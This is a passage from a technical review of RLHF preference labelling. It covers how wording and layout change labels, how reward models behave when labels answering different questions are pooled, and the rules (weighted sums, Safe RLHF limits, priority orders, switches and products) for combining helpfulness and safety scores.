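Applying a rule to new material was harder. When the researchers taught people one of the two rules in one simulated world and tested them in another, only the simpler rule had a significant effect on their choices. The other rule required people to work out how far each path fell short of the best possible one. People taught that rule reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect fatigue. Labellers may also struggle to apply a complicated conflict rule to subjects that the examples don't cover.

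### How wording and layout change the labels

Survey researchers have known for decades that small changes in a question can alter the answers. Asking whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements gives different results from asking whether it should "allow" them. Opinion questions are more sensitive to such changes than factual ones, which is a concern for RLHF because many of its questions ask for opinions.

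Kern and colleagues showed that layout matters even when the definitions stay the same. They randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task that involved labelling tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. In each version, three people labelled each of the same 3,000 tweets.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
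| For each tweet, hate speech and then offensive language | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| For each tweet, offensive language and then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Some people may have ticked one label and moved on, although they could have chosen both. Seeing the labels together may also have made people concentrate on the difference between them. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

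When people went through all their tweets twice, they used each label more often if it came in the first pass. Kern and colleagues suspect fatigue in the second pass but didn't test for it. So separate passes might reduce the halo effect but could introduce a different bias.

The labels for individual tweets also differed between layouts. For hate speech, the majority labels from any two layouts had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.48 to 0.60. Part of this is ordinary disagreement between annotators, since different people labelled each version, but no layout had a second group of annotators to measure how much. The overall percentages are better evidence that layout matters, because they average over thousands of labels.

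The layout also affected classifiers trained on the labels. Those trained on single-screen labels were the worst at predicting offensive language, even when tested on single-screen labels. But no layout was clearly best, and Kern and colleagues recommend using several instead of one. The size of these effects is hard to predict. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, people labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when asked about hate speech first and 39.3% when asked about it second. The corresponding difference in the new experiment was only 1.4 percentage points.

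These studies concern labels for single texts. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested wording on comparisons, the usual format in RLHF. Participants first learned how a vehicle on a grid gains and loses points, then compared pairs of short paths. Nine people answered each version of the question:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

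The difference matters when a path collects points now but leads away from a larger reward. The wording about immediate outcomes made people pay slightly more attention to the points within the path, a statistically significant shift. The wording about decision-making had no significant effect, perhaps because people already tended to judge paths by the quality of the decisions.

In a follow-up with ten people per question, the vehicle could enter tunnels that led to random places. The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make them consider where the vehicle ended up. This wording significantly increased the weight people gave to good decisions, but had no significant effect in the intended direction. A designer can't assume that a new wording will have the intended effect.

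The groups were small, and the significance tests compared individual answers, so one or two unusual participants could explain a slight shift. Paths on a grid are also much simpler than chatbot responses. The experiments are better evidence that wording can change preference labels than evidence of how large the change would be in RLHF.

### Rewriting a vague question

Suppose labellers answer "Which response is more helpful and honest?" for a general-purpose chatbot that can't search the web. The question mixes what the designers consider helpful with matters of fact, and "honest" could mean either that a response is accurate or that it doesn't pretend to know more than it does. The designers could replace it with three questions, each on its own screen.

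| Question | Definition | Ignore | Ties and doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this response contain a serious factual error? (for each response) | A false statement that could change what the user does or believes about the subject | Tone, length and usefulness | Look up the main claims; choose "couldn't check" if no reliable source settles them |
| Does this response overclaim? (for each response) | It claims knowledge the chatbot can't have or an action it can't take | Whether the claim happens to be true | Choose "can't tell" if the chatbot's abilities are unclear |
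| Which response would help the user more if every statement in both were true? | It makes more progress on what the user asked for | Factual errors, and any length or formatting that doesn't affect the task | Choose "about the same" if either would serve equally well, and "can't tell" if the request is unclear |

If the developer also needs an overall winner, a conflict rule can supply it. A response with a serious factual error loses to one without. If that doesn't separate them, a response that overclaims loses to one that doesn't. If they are still level, the more helpful response wins, and equally helpful responses tie. Pairs with a "couldn't check" or "can't tell" answer go to another labeller.

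Suppose a user asks how to remove red wine from a wool jumper. Response A gives eight clear steps, including one to apply chlorine bleach. Response B recommends cold water and wool detergent, and adds that an old stain may not come out. With the original question, a labeller who doesn't know that bleach damages wool might well choose A for its detail. With the rewritten version, a labeller who checks the bleach advice marks a serious error in A. Neither response overclaims, and A would be more helpful if its advice were sound. B wins under the conflict rule, and the developer can see from the labeller's answers that the error in A decided the result.

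This rule, unlike InstructGPT's exception, can't create a cycle unless the helpfulness answers already contain one, because labellers judge errors and overclaiming separately for each response. But a reply that says almost nothing beats a useful answer with one serious mistake, because it contains no errors. The developer could fix this by ranking responses that attempt the task above those that don't, but then a response that confidently gives the wrong medication dose would beat one that admits not knowing. Which of these is worse depends on what the chatbot is for, so no experiment can determine it.

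The other steps vary in how much evidence supports them.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Add detailed guidelines to the short definitions | Experiment on hate speech labels, with much higher agreement |
| Let labellers practise with feedback | Experiment on simulated paths, with less success on new material |
| Explain what the chatbot can do | Experiment on driving clips; no direct test on chatbot responses |
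| Separate the attributes | Dai and colleagues' comparison, which has several weak points |
| Require fact-checking | Evidence that labellers miss errors, but no separate test of the remedy |
| Use separate screens | Judgment; layout affects labels, but no layout has proved best |
| List what to ignore | Judgment; no comparison with and without the list |
| Separate ties from "can't tell" | Judgment, based on what the reward model needs |
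| Choose the conflict rule | A value judgment, although logic can reveal cycles |

There is also some support for having labellers answer the narrow questions before they choose a winner. In experiments in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), labellers failed to notice when researchers had swapped their recorded preferences. The paper recommends, among other remedies, making people state their criteria before they choose. Its experiments demonstrate the problem but do not show that this remedy works. A labeller who has stated a criterion may also stick to it even when the response raises something more important.

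A developer can test the rewrite on a small scale by randomly assigning labellers to the old or new instructions and giving both groups the same pairs. The test should include some planted errors and, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, repeat a few pairs in a later session.

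## Training one reward model on answers to different questions

A developer who asks several narrow questions gets several sets of preference labels. The simplest way to use them is to pool them and train one reward model. Anthropic did this with its two sets, after reversing the labels from the task in which labellers chose the more harmful response.

The question then becomes hidden context, which affects the labels but is not given to the reward model. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) also counts the labeller's identity, facts that only the labeller could see, and random lapses of judgment as hidden context. The same mathematics applies to all of them, and the paper proves what a Bradley-Terry model learns from labels made under a mixture of hidden contexts.

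### Ranking by Borda count

Take n possible responses to one prompt, and let p(a, b) be the share of all the pooled labels on a and b that favour a. The Borda count of a is its average share of wins:

Borda(a) = [p(a, b₁) + p(a, b₂) + … + p(a, bₙ)] / n

The sum includes a comparison of a with itself, which counts as half a win. The Borda count is named after an 18th-century voting rule in which a candidate earns a point each time a voter ranks them above another candidate. According to the theorem, a Bradley-Terry reward model scores a above b exactly when a has the higher Borda count.

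The reason lies in how the fitting works. Training adjusts each score until no small change would reduce the loss. For the score of a, this happens when

sum over b of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))) = sum over b of p(a, b)

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is a's actual number of wins. The model can therefore mispredict individual pairs as long as its predicted win rate for each response is correct. Because all the responses face the same opponents, a higher score always means more predicted wins, so the response with more actual wins must have the higher score.

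The result is older than RLHF. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. The proof assumes that labels are unlimited, that labellers compare every pair equally often, and that each response's score can change independently of the others. Real reward models break the last assumption because the same parameters produce every score. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model with shared parameters can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every labeller prefers the same one. A real reward model's ranking may therefore differ from the Borda count ranking that training aims for.

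With only two responses, the Borda count is a majority vote. Suppose labellers judged the two responses to the serial-killer prompt in the same proportions as Anthropic's whole dataset, which has 118,000 helpfulness labels and 44,000 harmlessness labels. If every labeller answered the question they were asked, the response that helps the killer would win 73% of the labels, and the reward model would score it about one point higher than the refusal. The number of labels collected for each question would then determine the weight of each attribute, whether or not the developer intended this.

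### When Borda count and average value disagree

Borda count measures how often a response wins but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a numerical example in which this changes the ranking. The table shows their numbers, with attributes added for illustration. Each number is a response's value by one question's standard, and the average weights each question by its share of the labels.

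| Response | Correctness (60% of labels) | Clarity (30%) | Politeness (10%) | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% of those with C. B wins 90% of its comparisons with C, so its Borda count is higher than A's. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these comparisons would predict that B beats A 54% of the time, although 60% of the labels on that pair favour A.

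A comes second under Borda count, even though its average value is more than twice B's and it beats both rivals head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the rule's known failures. Halpern and colleagues explain that the rule rewards broad acceptability, so it tends to pick a compromise that nobody much dislikes. Critics object that this favours bland responses over distinctive ones.

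The ranking also depends on which other responses are in the set. Without C, A would come first. A would also come first if the set included two more paraphrases of B that labellers considered exactly as good as B, since A's Borda count would then be 0.58 and B's 0.56. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular problem for language models, which often produce the same answer in many slightly different forms. One correction they describe gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others.

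No formula can recover the average value from pooled choices alone. Suppose response B beats A by three points on helpfulness and loses by one on harmlessness. In a second case, B wins by one on helpfulness and loses by three on harmlessness. With equal numbers of labels from each question, both cases produce the same even split, but B has the higher average in the first and A in the second. Any method that uses only the labels must give the same answer to both.

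Hidden context does less damage when it adds the same kind of random variation to every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the reward model's ranking then generally matches the ranking by average utility. Such variation may describe labellers who are sometimes careless, but it doesn't describe a change of question, which systematically favours some responses over others.

### A test on Anthropic's labels

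Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 2 7B on helpfulness labels, on harmlessness labels and on both pooled together. They tested each model on 187 pairs of responses, one harmful and one safe. They also measured helpfulness accuracy, the share of Anthropic's helpfulness test pairs in which the reward model scored the labeller's choice higher.

| Training labels | Harmful response scored above the safe one | Helpfulness accuracy |
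|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of the helpfulness accuracy but scored the harmful response higher in a quarter of the pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to pooling the labels. A harmful response is often the more helpful one, so it wins comparisons labelled for helpfulness, and the reward model cannot discount those wins.

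These figures come from a partly relabelled version of Anthropic's data. With the original labels, the combined model could tell from the prompt which question applied. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the opposite question. When GPT-3.5 answered the same question as the original labeller, it agreed with the labeller 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's own researchers had. The experiment is good evidence of what pooling can do when the model can't tell from the prompt which question applies, but it probably exaggerates the effect on the original data.

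The model trained on harmlessness performed at chance on helpfulness, whereas Bai and colleagues had found accuracy far below chance. The relabelling may also explain this difference, because the training data now included harmlessness judgments about ordinary requests, where refusing has no particular advantage.

### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, replaces the single score with a distribution of possible scores. In one version, the reward model gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the scores spread. The predicted chance that a labeller prefers a to b is

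p(a preferred to b) = Φ[(μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)]

where Φ converts its input into a probability using the normal (bell-shaped) distribution. In the other version, the model divides the probability among ten evenly spaced scores. Both versions train on ordinary preference labels. If a type of response wins easily on some questions and loses badly on others, a wide spread fits its labels best.

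The developer can then compare responses by a low estimate of their scores instead of the mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the score that a response has only a 1% chance of falling below, which for the normal distribution is μ − 2.33σ. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, while a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but its low estimate is −2.7 and the refusal's is −0.2, so the refusal ranks higher.

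| Reward model trained on combined labels | Harmful response scored above the safe one | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, compared by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, compared by low estimate | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, compared by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, compared by low estimate | 13.4% | 66.2% |

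The best version cut the number of failures from about 47 pairs to 25 but lowered helpfulness accuracy by two percentage points. The other version cut failures by only about nine pairs. When answers were compared by their mean scores, both distributional models did worse than the ordinary one, so the benefit came from the cautious comparison. Even the best version failed far more often than the model trained on harmlessness alone, which failed on seven pairs. The researchers tested the reward models but did not train a chatbot with them.

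A developer can also use the spread to detect that something is missing from the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that the prompt and response account for. In the version with a mean and standard deviation, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the combined set. Zhang and colleagues later tested similar models for finding individual pairs on which labellers disagree, because collecting several labels for every pair is expensive.

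But a wide spread doesn't show why labellers disagreed. Comparing responses by their low estimates penalises a response whether labellers disagreed because it was dangerous or because it contained an odd joke, which may be a sensible default for safety but a poor one for poetry.

### When the prompt reveals the question

Bai and colleagues got more encouraging results for pooling in their own experiments. They ran their mixture experiment on reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The larger models were more accurate on both kinds of test, and their accuracy depended less on the proportions of the mixture. The smallest models did best with a fairly balanced mixture, while the accuracy of the largest hardly changed across a wide range of mixtures.

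They also varied the weight of the harmlessness labels directly:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest model and by 1.5% for the largest. If the reward model were averaging two contradictory sets of labels, a tenfold increase in the weight of one set should have changed accuracy much more.

Bai and colleagues suggest that the reward models may first identify which kind of data a response comes from and then score it accordingly. Anthropic's records don't include the question raters were asked, but the prompt nearly always indicates it. A request for help with a burglary almost certainly comes from the harmfulness task, and a request to edit a cover letter from the helpfulness task. Larger models are probably better at telling the two apart. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform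 Forgetting*, checked the earliest tranche of the data and found that fewer than 1% of prompts appeared in both sets, and that no pair of responses had opposite labels in the two.

The separation isn't perfect. Reward models trained only on helpfulness predicted labellers' choices with about the right confidence, while those trained on the mixture were slightly underconfident, as one would expect if their scores were sometimes a compromise between the two questions. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) also found a drawback in training language models on both of Anthropic's sets at once. The standard method did worse than methods using soft labels, which record a probability instead of a definite winner.

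A prompt can't reveal the question in several common situations:

- **The developer asks both questions about the same responses.** Dai and colleagues did this, so each prompt in their data has a helpfulness label and a harmlessness label.
- **The attributes apply to every prompt.** A request for a summary gives no clue whether the labeller judged its accuracy or its clarity.
- **Labellers read one question differently.** Nothing in a prompt records what each of them took "helpful" to mean.
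- **The prompt looks like the wrong kind.** A reward model that takes a question about killing a frozen program for a harmful request will favour a refusal.

Relying on the prompt causes another problem, which *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) explains in causal terms. Suppose medical experts ask more specialised questions than other people and also prefer answers full of jargon. A reward model trained on their choices can learn to favour jargon in answers to specialised questions. It will then wrongly favour jargon when a patient asks one, because the data contains few examples of patients judging such answers.

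Anthropic's data similarly provides little evidence about which of two careful replies to a dangerous request is more helpful. To fill this gap, the developer would have to ask both questions about both kinds of prompt, not just record which question was asked for each existing comparison. The kind of prompt would then no longer indicate which question was asked, so a developer who pooled the new data without recording the question could end up with a worse reward model despite having better data.

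Bhandari and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of prompts creates much of the apparent conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained Llama 3.1 8B by direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. They measured accuracy as the share of test pairs in which training moved the model towards the preferred response, so 50% means no net effect. On Anthropic's data, training for helpfulness left harmlessness accuracy at 41.1%, and training for harmlessness left helpfulness accuracy at 38.1%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where both questions concern the same responses, training for helpfulness raised harmlessness accuracy to 73.5%. The datasets differ in other ways too, but training on answers to one question need not move the model in the wrong direction on the other.

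### Telling the reward model the question

The most direct solution is to include the rating question in the reward model's input. The two labels on the serial-killer prompt then no longer conflict, because the input specifies that one rates helpfulness and the other harmlessness. DeepMind's rule model for Sparrow took the text of the rule as input in this way, along with the conversation.

Pitis and colleagues favour this approach over a distribution of scores, which leaves the conflict unresolved. They built a dataset in which the preferred response always depends on a stated criterion. In one example, the user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response is preferred if the criterion is nutritional and historical facts, and the other if it is the economic impact on the food industry. Since every pair appears once with each criterion, a model that ignores the criterion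 can only score 50%.

| Model | Accuracy without the criterion | Accuracy with the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B reward model | 51.0% | 86.7% |
| The same model after training on such pairs | 51.1% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% |

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the dataset, and Pitis and colleagues deliberately made the right answer easy to recognise, so the 98.5% is not a reliable estimate of accuracy on real labels. On RewardBench, describing what each part of the test measured raised the trained model's accuracy only from 83.8% to 87.1%, but most of those pairs have a clear winner even without the description.

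A reward model can also fail to apply the criterion in its input. When Pitis and colleagues asked for bad examples and specified that poor responses should get higher ratings, the original Mistral reward model still matched people's ordinary preferences in 65% of pairs from Chatbot Arena. Extra training reduced this to 52%, and GPT-4 Turbo matched them in 39%. A model that followed the instruction should have matched those preferences much less often. A developer who adds the question to the input therefore needs to check that changing the question changes the scores.

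In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a reward model can apply criteria it hasn't seen before. They wrote 200 principles, such as a preference for clear language without jargon, and used 150 for training and the other 50 for testing. Their model ranked 81.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 67.4% for a version trained and tested without the principles. The gap is smaller than in Pitis and colleagues' data, probably because some responses are better by almost any principle. AI models supplied the correct rankings, and the researchers kept only those that two people had checked and accepted.

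Yu and colleagues also found that principles worked better when they set clear priorities among goals, which is similar to the advice for human labellers. *RLBFF* (2025) draws 1,414 principles, such as "clarity of guidance", from human feedback. Its test uses only judgments on which all three labellers agreed, so it provides little evidence about principles that people interpret differently.

Even without a record of the question, a reward model may be able to infer a person's standard from a few examples of their choices. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) and *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024) both take this approach. Pitis and colleagues tried a version of it with five invented users. Their reward model matched 53% of the choices without any information about the user, 76% with a profile that GPT-4 Turbo inferred from 32 earlier choices, and 80% with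 the true profile.

This works only if the developer knows which labels belong together. Halpern and colleagues point out that, with one comparison per person, an indifferent population looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposing views. Under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell them apart. The examples must also include cases where the standards conflict. In *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, which used helpfulness and honesty, accuracy fell as the share of conflicting examples fell, because when one response is both more helpful and more honest, the label doesn't show which quality the person was judging.

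## Combining separate attribute scores by an explicit rule

A developer who keeps the answers to narrow questions separate gets several scores for each response, but reinforcement learning needs a single reward. Combining the scores requires a decision about how much risk a given gain in helpfulness is worth. Labellers who answer an overall question make this trade-off implicitly. If the developer pools the labels instead, the trade-off depends, unintentionally, on how many labels were collected for each question. Designers can also write the trade-off down as a formula.

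Suppose a user asks how thieves get into locked cars. One response gives step-by-step instructions, another gives an overview of well-known methods, and a third declines but suggests ways to protect a car. The table shows each response's helpfulness and safety scores, from 0 to 1, and the results of combining them under different rules.

| | Instructions | Overview | Refusal | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
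| Helpfulness score | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | |
| Safety score | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | |
| Weighted sum, 60% on helpfulness | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.52 | Instructions |
| Weighted sum, 50% on helpfulness | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | Refusal |
| Limit: most helpful response with safety of at least 0.5 | Excluded | 0.5 | 0.2 | Overview |
| Priority: safety first, helpfulness only to break ties | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | Refusal |
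| Switch: safety score if below 0.15, otherwise helpfulness | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Overview |
| Product: helpfulness × safety | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Overview |

### Weighted sums

The simplest rule gives each attribute a fixed weight:

reward = w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × safety

In the example, the refusal scores highest if w is below 0.5625, and the instructions score highest if it is above. Designers can't make the overview win by adjusting w. On a graph of helpfulness against safety, the overview lies just below the straight line that joins the other two responses, and a weighted sum always gives at least one end of such a line a higher score than a point beneath it.

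Giving an attribute more weight may not improve its score. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training language models to write process models, which are formal descriptions of a procedure. When 60% of the reward depended on correct syntax, the syntax score was 0.662, compared with 0.926 with a reward that did not emphasize syntax. The language model had come to produce a narrow range of outputs, most of which broke the syntax rules.

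### A limit on harm

Instead of pricing harm, designers can set a limit on it and ask for the most helpful response within that limit. Dai and colleagues built Safe RLHF on this idea. Their reward model is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on helpfulness labels. They also train a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. For each pair, its loss is

loss = −log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂)

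where C₁ is the cost of the response that labellers ranked as more harmful, C₂ is the cost of the other, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The label s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one.

The first term ranks the two responses. The other two terms push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. For example, a response with a cost of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss if its label is "unsafe" and 2.13 if its label is "safe". These terms make zero a meaningful point on the scale, unlike in an ordinary reward model, so it is a natural place to set the limit. In the first round of training, the cost model put 96% of test responses on the correct side of zero. In the next two rounds, the figure was about 85%.

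Dai and colleagues limited the average cost because they considered the ideal, keeping every response below the limit, too hard to guarantee. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. A cost of −3 means the model predicts a 95% chance of a "safe" label.

The language model then trains to maximise

(reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ)

where λ, the multiplier, sets the importance of harm. The algorithm alternates between updating the language model and updating λ:

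log(new λ) = log(old λ) + α × old λ × (average cost − limit)

In the first round, λ started at 1 and α was 0.01. One update raises λ from 1 to about 1.02 if the average cost is 2 points above the limit, or lowers it to about 0.98 if the cost is 2 points below. These changes add up over many updates. When λ reaches 3, cost carries three-quarters of the weight in the objective, up from half at the start. Once the responses are safe enough, λ shrinks and helpfulness counts for more again.

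A limit on the average still allows some dangerous responses. In the car example, suppose the average safety score must be at least 0.5. A model that always gives the overview meets the limit, with an average helpfulness of 0.5. But a model that gives the instructions 55% of the time and refuses the other 45% also meets it, because the very safe refusals offset the dangerous instructions, and its average helpfulness is 0.585. For any given λ, the objective is still a weighted sum, so maximizing it still favours the extremes over compromises like the overview. A stricter limit would make the instructions rarer without ruling them out.

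*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) continues work on the method. It covers any number of goals and limits, and aims to guarantee that the final model settles on a solution.

### What Safe RLHF achieved

Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B through three rounds of labelling and training. According to their labellers, the share of harmful responses to the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which correspond to beating the original model about 89% and 80% of the time.

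These figures measure the whole process, not only the rule for combining scores. The researchers collected new labels in each round and, from the second round, added prompts that had exposed weaknesses in the model. They don't describe any competing method that went through the same three rounds.

To test the adjustable multiplier, they compared it with a fixed one:

reward − ν × cost, with ν = 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100

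GPT-4 judged the results. The two lowest and three highest weights improved one attribute at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better, but still improved the model less than Safe RLHF. If λ had settled at a single value, a fixed weight of that size would have given the same objective. Safe RLHF's advantage therefore probably comes from finding a suitable weight automatically, or from varying it during training. The best fixed weight may also lie between the seven widely spaced values tested.

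Ji and colleagues made a broader comparison on the BeaverTails data, which included a mixed ranking in which labellers weighed helpfulness and harmlessness together. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model to Alpaca-7B.

| Labels and training method | More helpful | More harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rankings, adjustable multiplier | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| Helpfulness ranking, highest of 14 harm classifiers as cost, adjustable multiplier | 74.00% | 64.50% |
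| Helpfulness ranking, average of 14 harm classifiers as cost, adjustable multiplier | 69.43% | 59.07% |
| Mixed ranking, no adjustable multiplier | 65.07% | 68.64% |

Separate rankings beat the mixed ranking by about 20 points on helpfulness and 14 on harmlessness. But the two models differed in training method as well as in the rating question, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the question alone. The classifier versions kept the adjustable multiplier but had no harmlessness ranking, and they did worse on harmlessness than the mixed ranking, so the multiplier can't explain the whole result.

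In the classifier versions, averaging can also understate a serious problem. A response that certainly falls into one of the 14 harm categories and no others has an average score of 1/14, or about 0.07, but a highest score of 1. Ji and colleagues note that a response in several categories isn't necessarily worse than a response in one.

### A strict order of priority

Designers can also rank the attributes, as in the conflict rule for the wine-stain example, so that a lower-ranked attribute matters only when responses tie on the higher ones. In the car example, no two responses have the same safety score, so safety alone determines the ranking and the refusal wins. Helpfulness matters only if the safety scores are grouped into categories coarse enough to produce ties. If every score of at least 0.5 counts as "safe", the overview and the refusal tie on safety, and the overview wins on helpfulness.

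Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, used a strict order to create preference labels for legal questions. Four language models answered 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, using passages that sometimes contained the necessary evidence and sometimes didn't. An AI judge then labelled each of the 2,400 responses. When the evidence was there, the order of priority was:

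1. whether the response attempted an answer
2. whether the passages supported it
3. whether it was correct
4. whether it was complete

When the evidence was missing, declining to answer beat any attempt. The researchers dropped ties, which left 1,220 labelled pairs.

When other AI judges relabelled the responses, 1,119 of these pairs (91.7%) kept the same winner and only 15 reversed. Most of this stability comes from the top of the list, where the choice between answering and declining decided 957 pairs. Judges almost never disagree about that choice. Franzone and colleagues report that 99.8% of those pairs kept the same winner, which implies that only about 62% of the pairs decided further down the list did. Completeness decided just 38 pairs. An order of priority can therefore produce reproducible labels even when its lower attributes have hardly any influence.

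Combining scores by an explicit rule can also train the reward model to rely on response length. Refusals averaged about 11 tokens and the answers they competed with about 100, so length alone was a good clue to which response was the refusal. Training on the original pairs raised one model's accuracy only from 59% to 62%. After the researchers rewrote responses to make their lengths similar, accuracy reached 82% on a test set rewritten in the same way.

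Other methods apply priorities during training. Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, argue that a weighted sum doesn't protect an order of priority, because a model can become less correct as it becomes more concise. Their method trains on the most important attribute on which a response falls short, and removes changes that would harm attributes ranked above it. On three mathematics benchmarks, it preserved the top-priority abilities better than the alternatives they tested. *CONCUR* (2026) applies the order of priority directly to the scores of every pair of responses in a group.

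### Switching between scores

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained its chatbots with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The researchers expected a single model to struggle with both, because it would have to recognise dangerous prompts as well as good responses. They combined the scores with a switch:

reward = safety score, if the prompt is tagged as risky or the safety score is below 0.15
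reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

The two reward models differed less than their names suggest, partly because each trained on some of the other's data. On Meta's safety test, the safety model chose correctly 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. On the helpfulness test, the safety model chose correctly 56.2% of the time and the helpfulness model 63.2%. Specialisation clearly improved accuracy on helpfulness but made little difference on safety. Meta doesn't report results for a single model trained on all the data, so these results don't show whether separate models were necessary.

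At the threshold of 0.15, 89% of the flagged responses were unsafe (precision), but only 55% of the unsafe responses were flagged (recall). The rule rewarded the other 45% for helpfulness alone if the prompt had no tag.

A switch also compares scores that measure different things. In the car example, the instructions get their safety score of 0.1 and the refusal gets its helpfulness score of 0.2. If the refusal were a flat "I can't help with that", with a helpfulness score of 0.05, the instructions would rank above it. Tagging the prompt as risky prevents this, because every response then gets its safety score, but it also makes the overview rank below the refusal.

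OpenAI's rule for GPT-5 has no sudden jump. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, multiply the two scores:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A clearly unsafe response scores zero however helpful it is, and a safe but useless one scores close to zero. The helpfulness score includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or offering a safe alternative, so the model can earn a good reward for these when a full answer would be unsafe. Anthropic's researchers had wanted the same behaviour from a "hostage negotiator". The formula has no visible weights, but it still trades safety against helpfulness, because doubling the helpfulness score makes up for halving the safety score.

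### Weights from data

Some researchers calculate the weights instead of choosing them. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate responses on ten safety rules, such as preventing discrimination, and found that rules with widely scattered ratings were worse at predicting which response people preferred. They measured scatter by entropy, which is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was as strong as −0.96.

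ENCORE therefore gives scattered rules less weight:

weight of rule k = exp(−Hₖ / 2) / sum of exp(−Hⱼ / 2) over all rules j

where Hₖ is the entropy of rule k. Suppose there are two rules, each with five possible ratings. One rule's ratings are spread evenly, so its entropy is 1.61. The other gives 90% of responses the same rating and splits the rest evenly, so its entropy is 0.46. Their weights are 36% and 64%.

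On the safety part of RewardBench, these weights gave 88.5% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 84.2% for random ones. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five groups of test pairs. A bigger problem is that entropy doesn't measure how much a rule matters, though it may indicate how reliable a rating is. Privacy, for example, may be hard to rate consistently and still deserve a large weight.

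Developers can also use data to put the scores on a common scale. If the responses to a prompt differ by 0.1 in helpfulness and by 0.8 in safety, safety has most of the influence when the weights are equal. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately within a group of responses before combining them. Training may still favour whichever reward is easier to increase. In experiments on mathematical problems, the researchers also made the reward for short answers depend on correctness, which helped to avoid large drops in correctness.

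### The case for a formula

The classic argument for combining scores by formula comes from psychology. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argues that people are good at choosing what to look for and at judging each item, but bad at putting the judgments together. In one study he cites, doctors recorded specific features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients survived, but a formula based on the recorded features did.

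The weights didn't even have to be good. Dawes and a colleague compared people's predictions with weighted sums of the same information. They first put the variables on a common scale and made sure each counted in the right direction. The table shows how well the predictions correlated with the outcomes.

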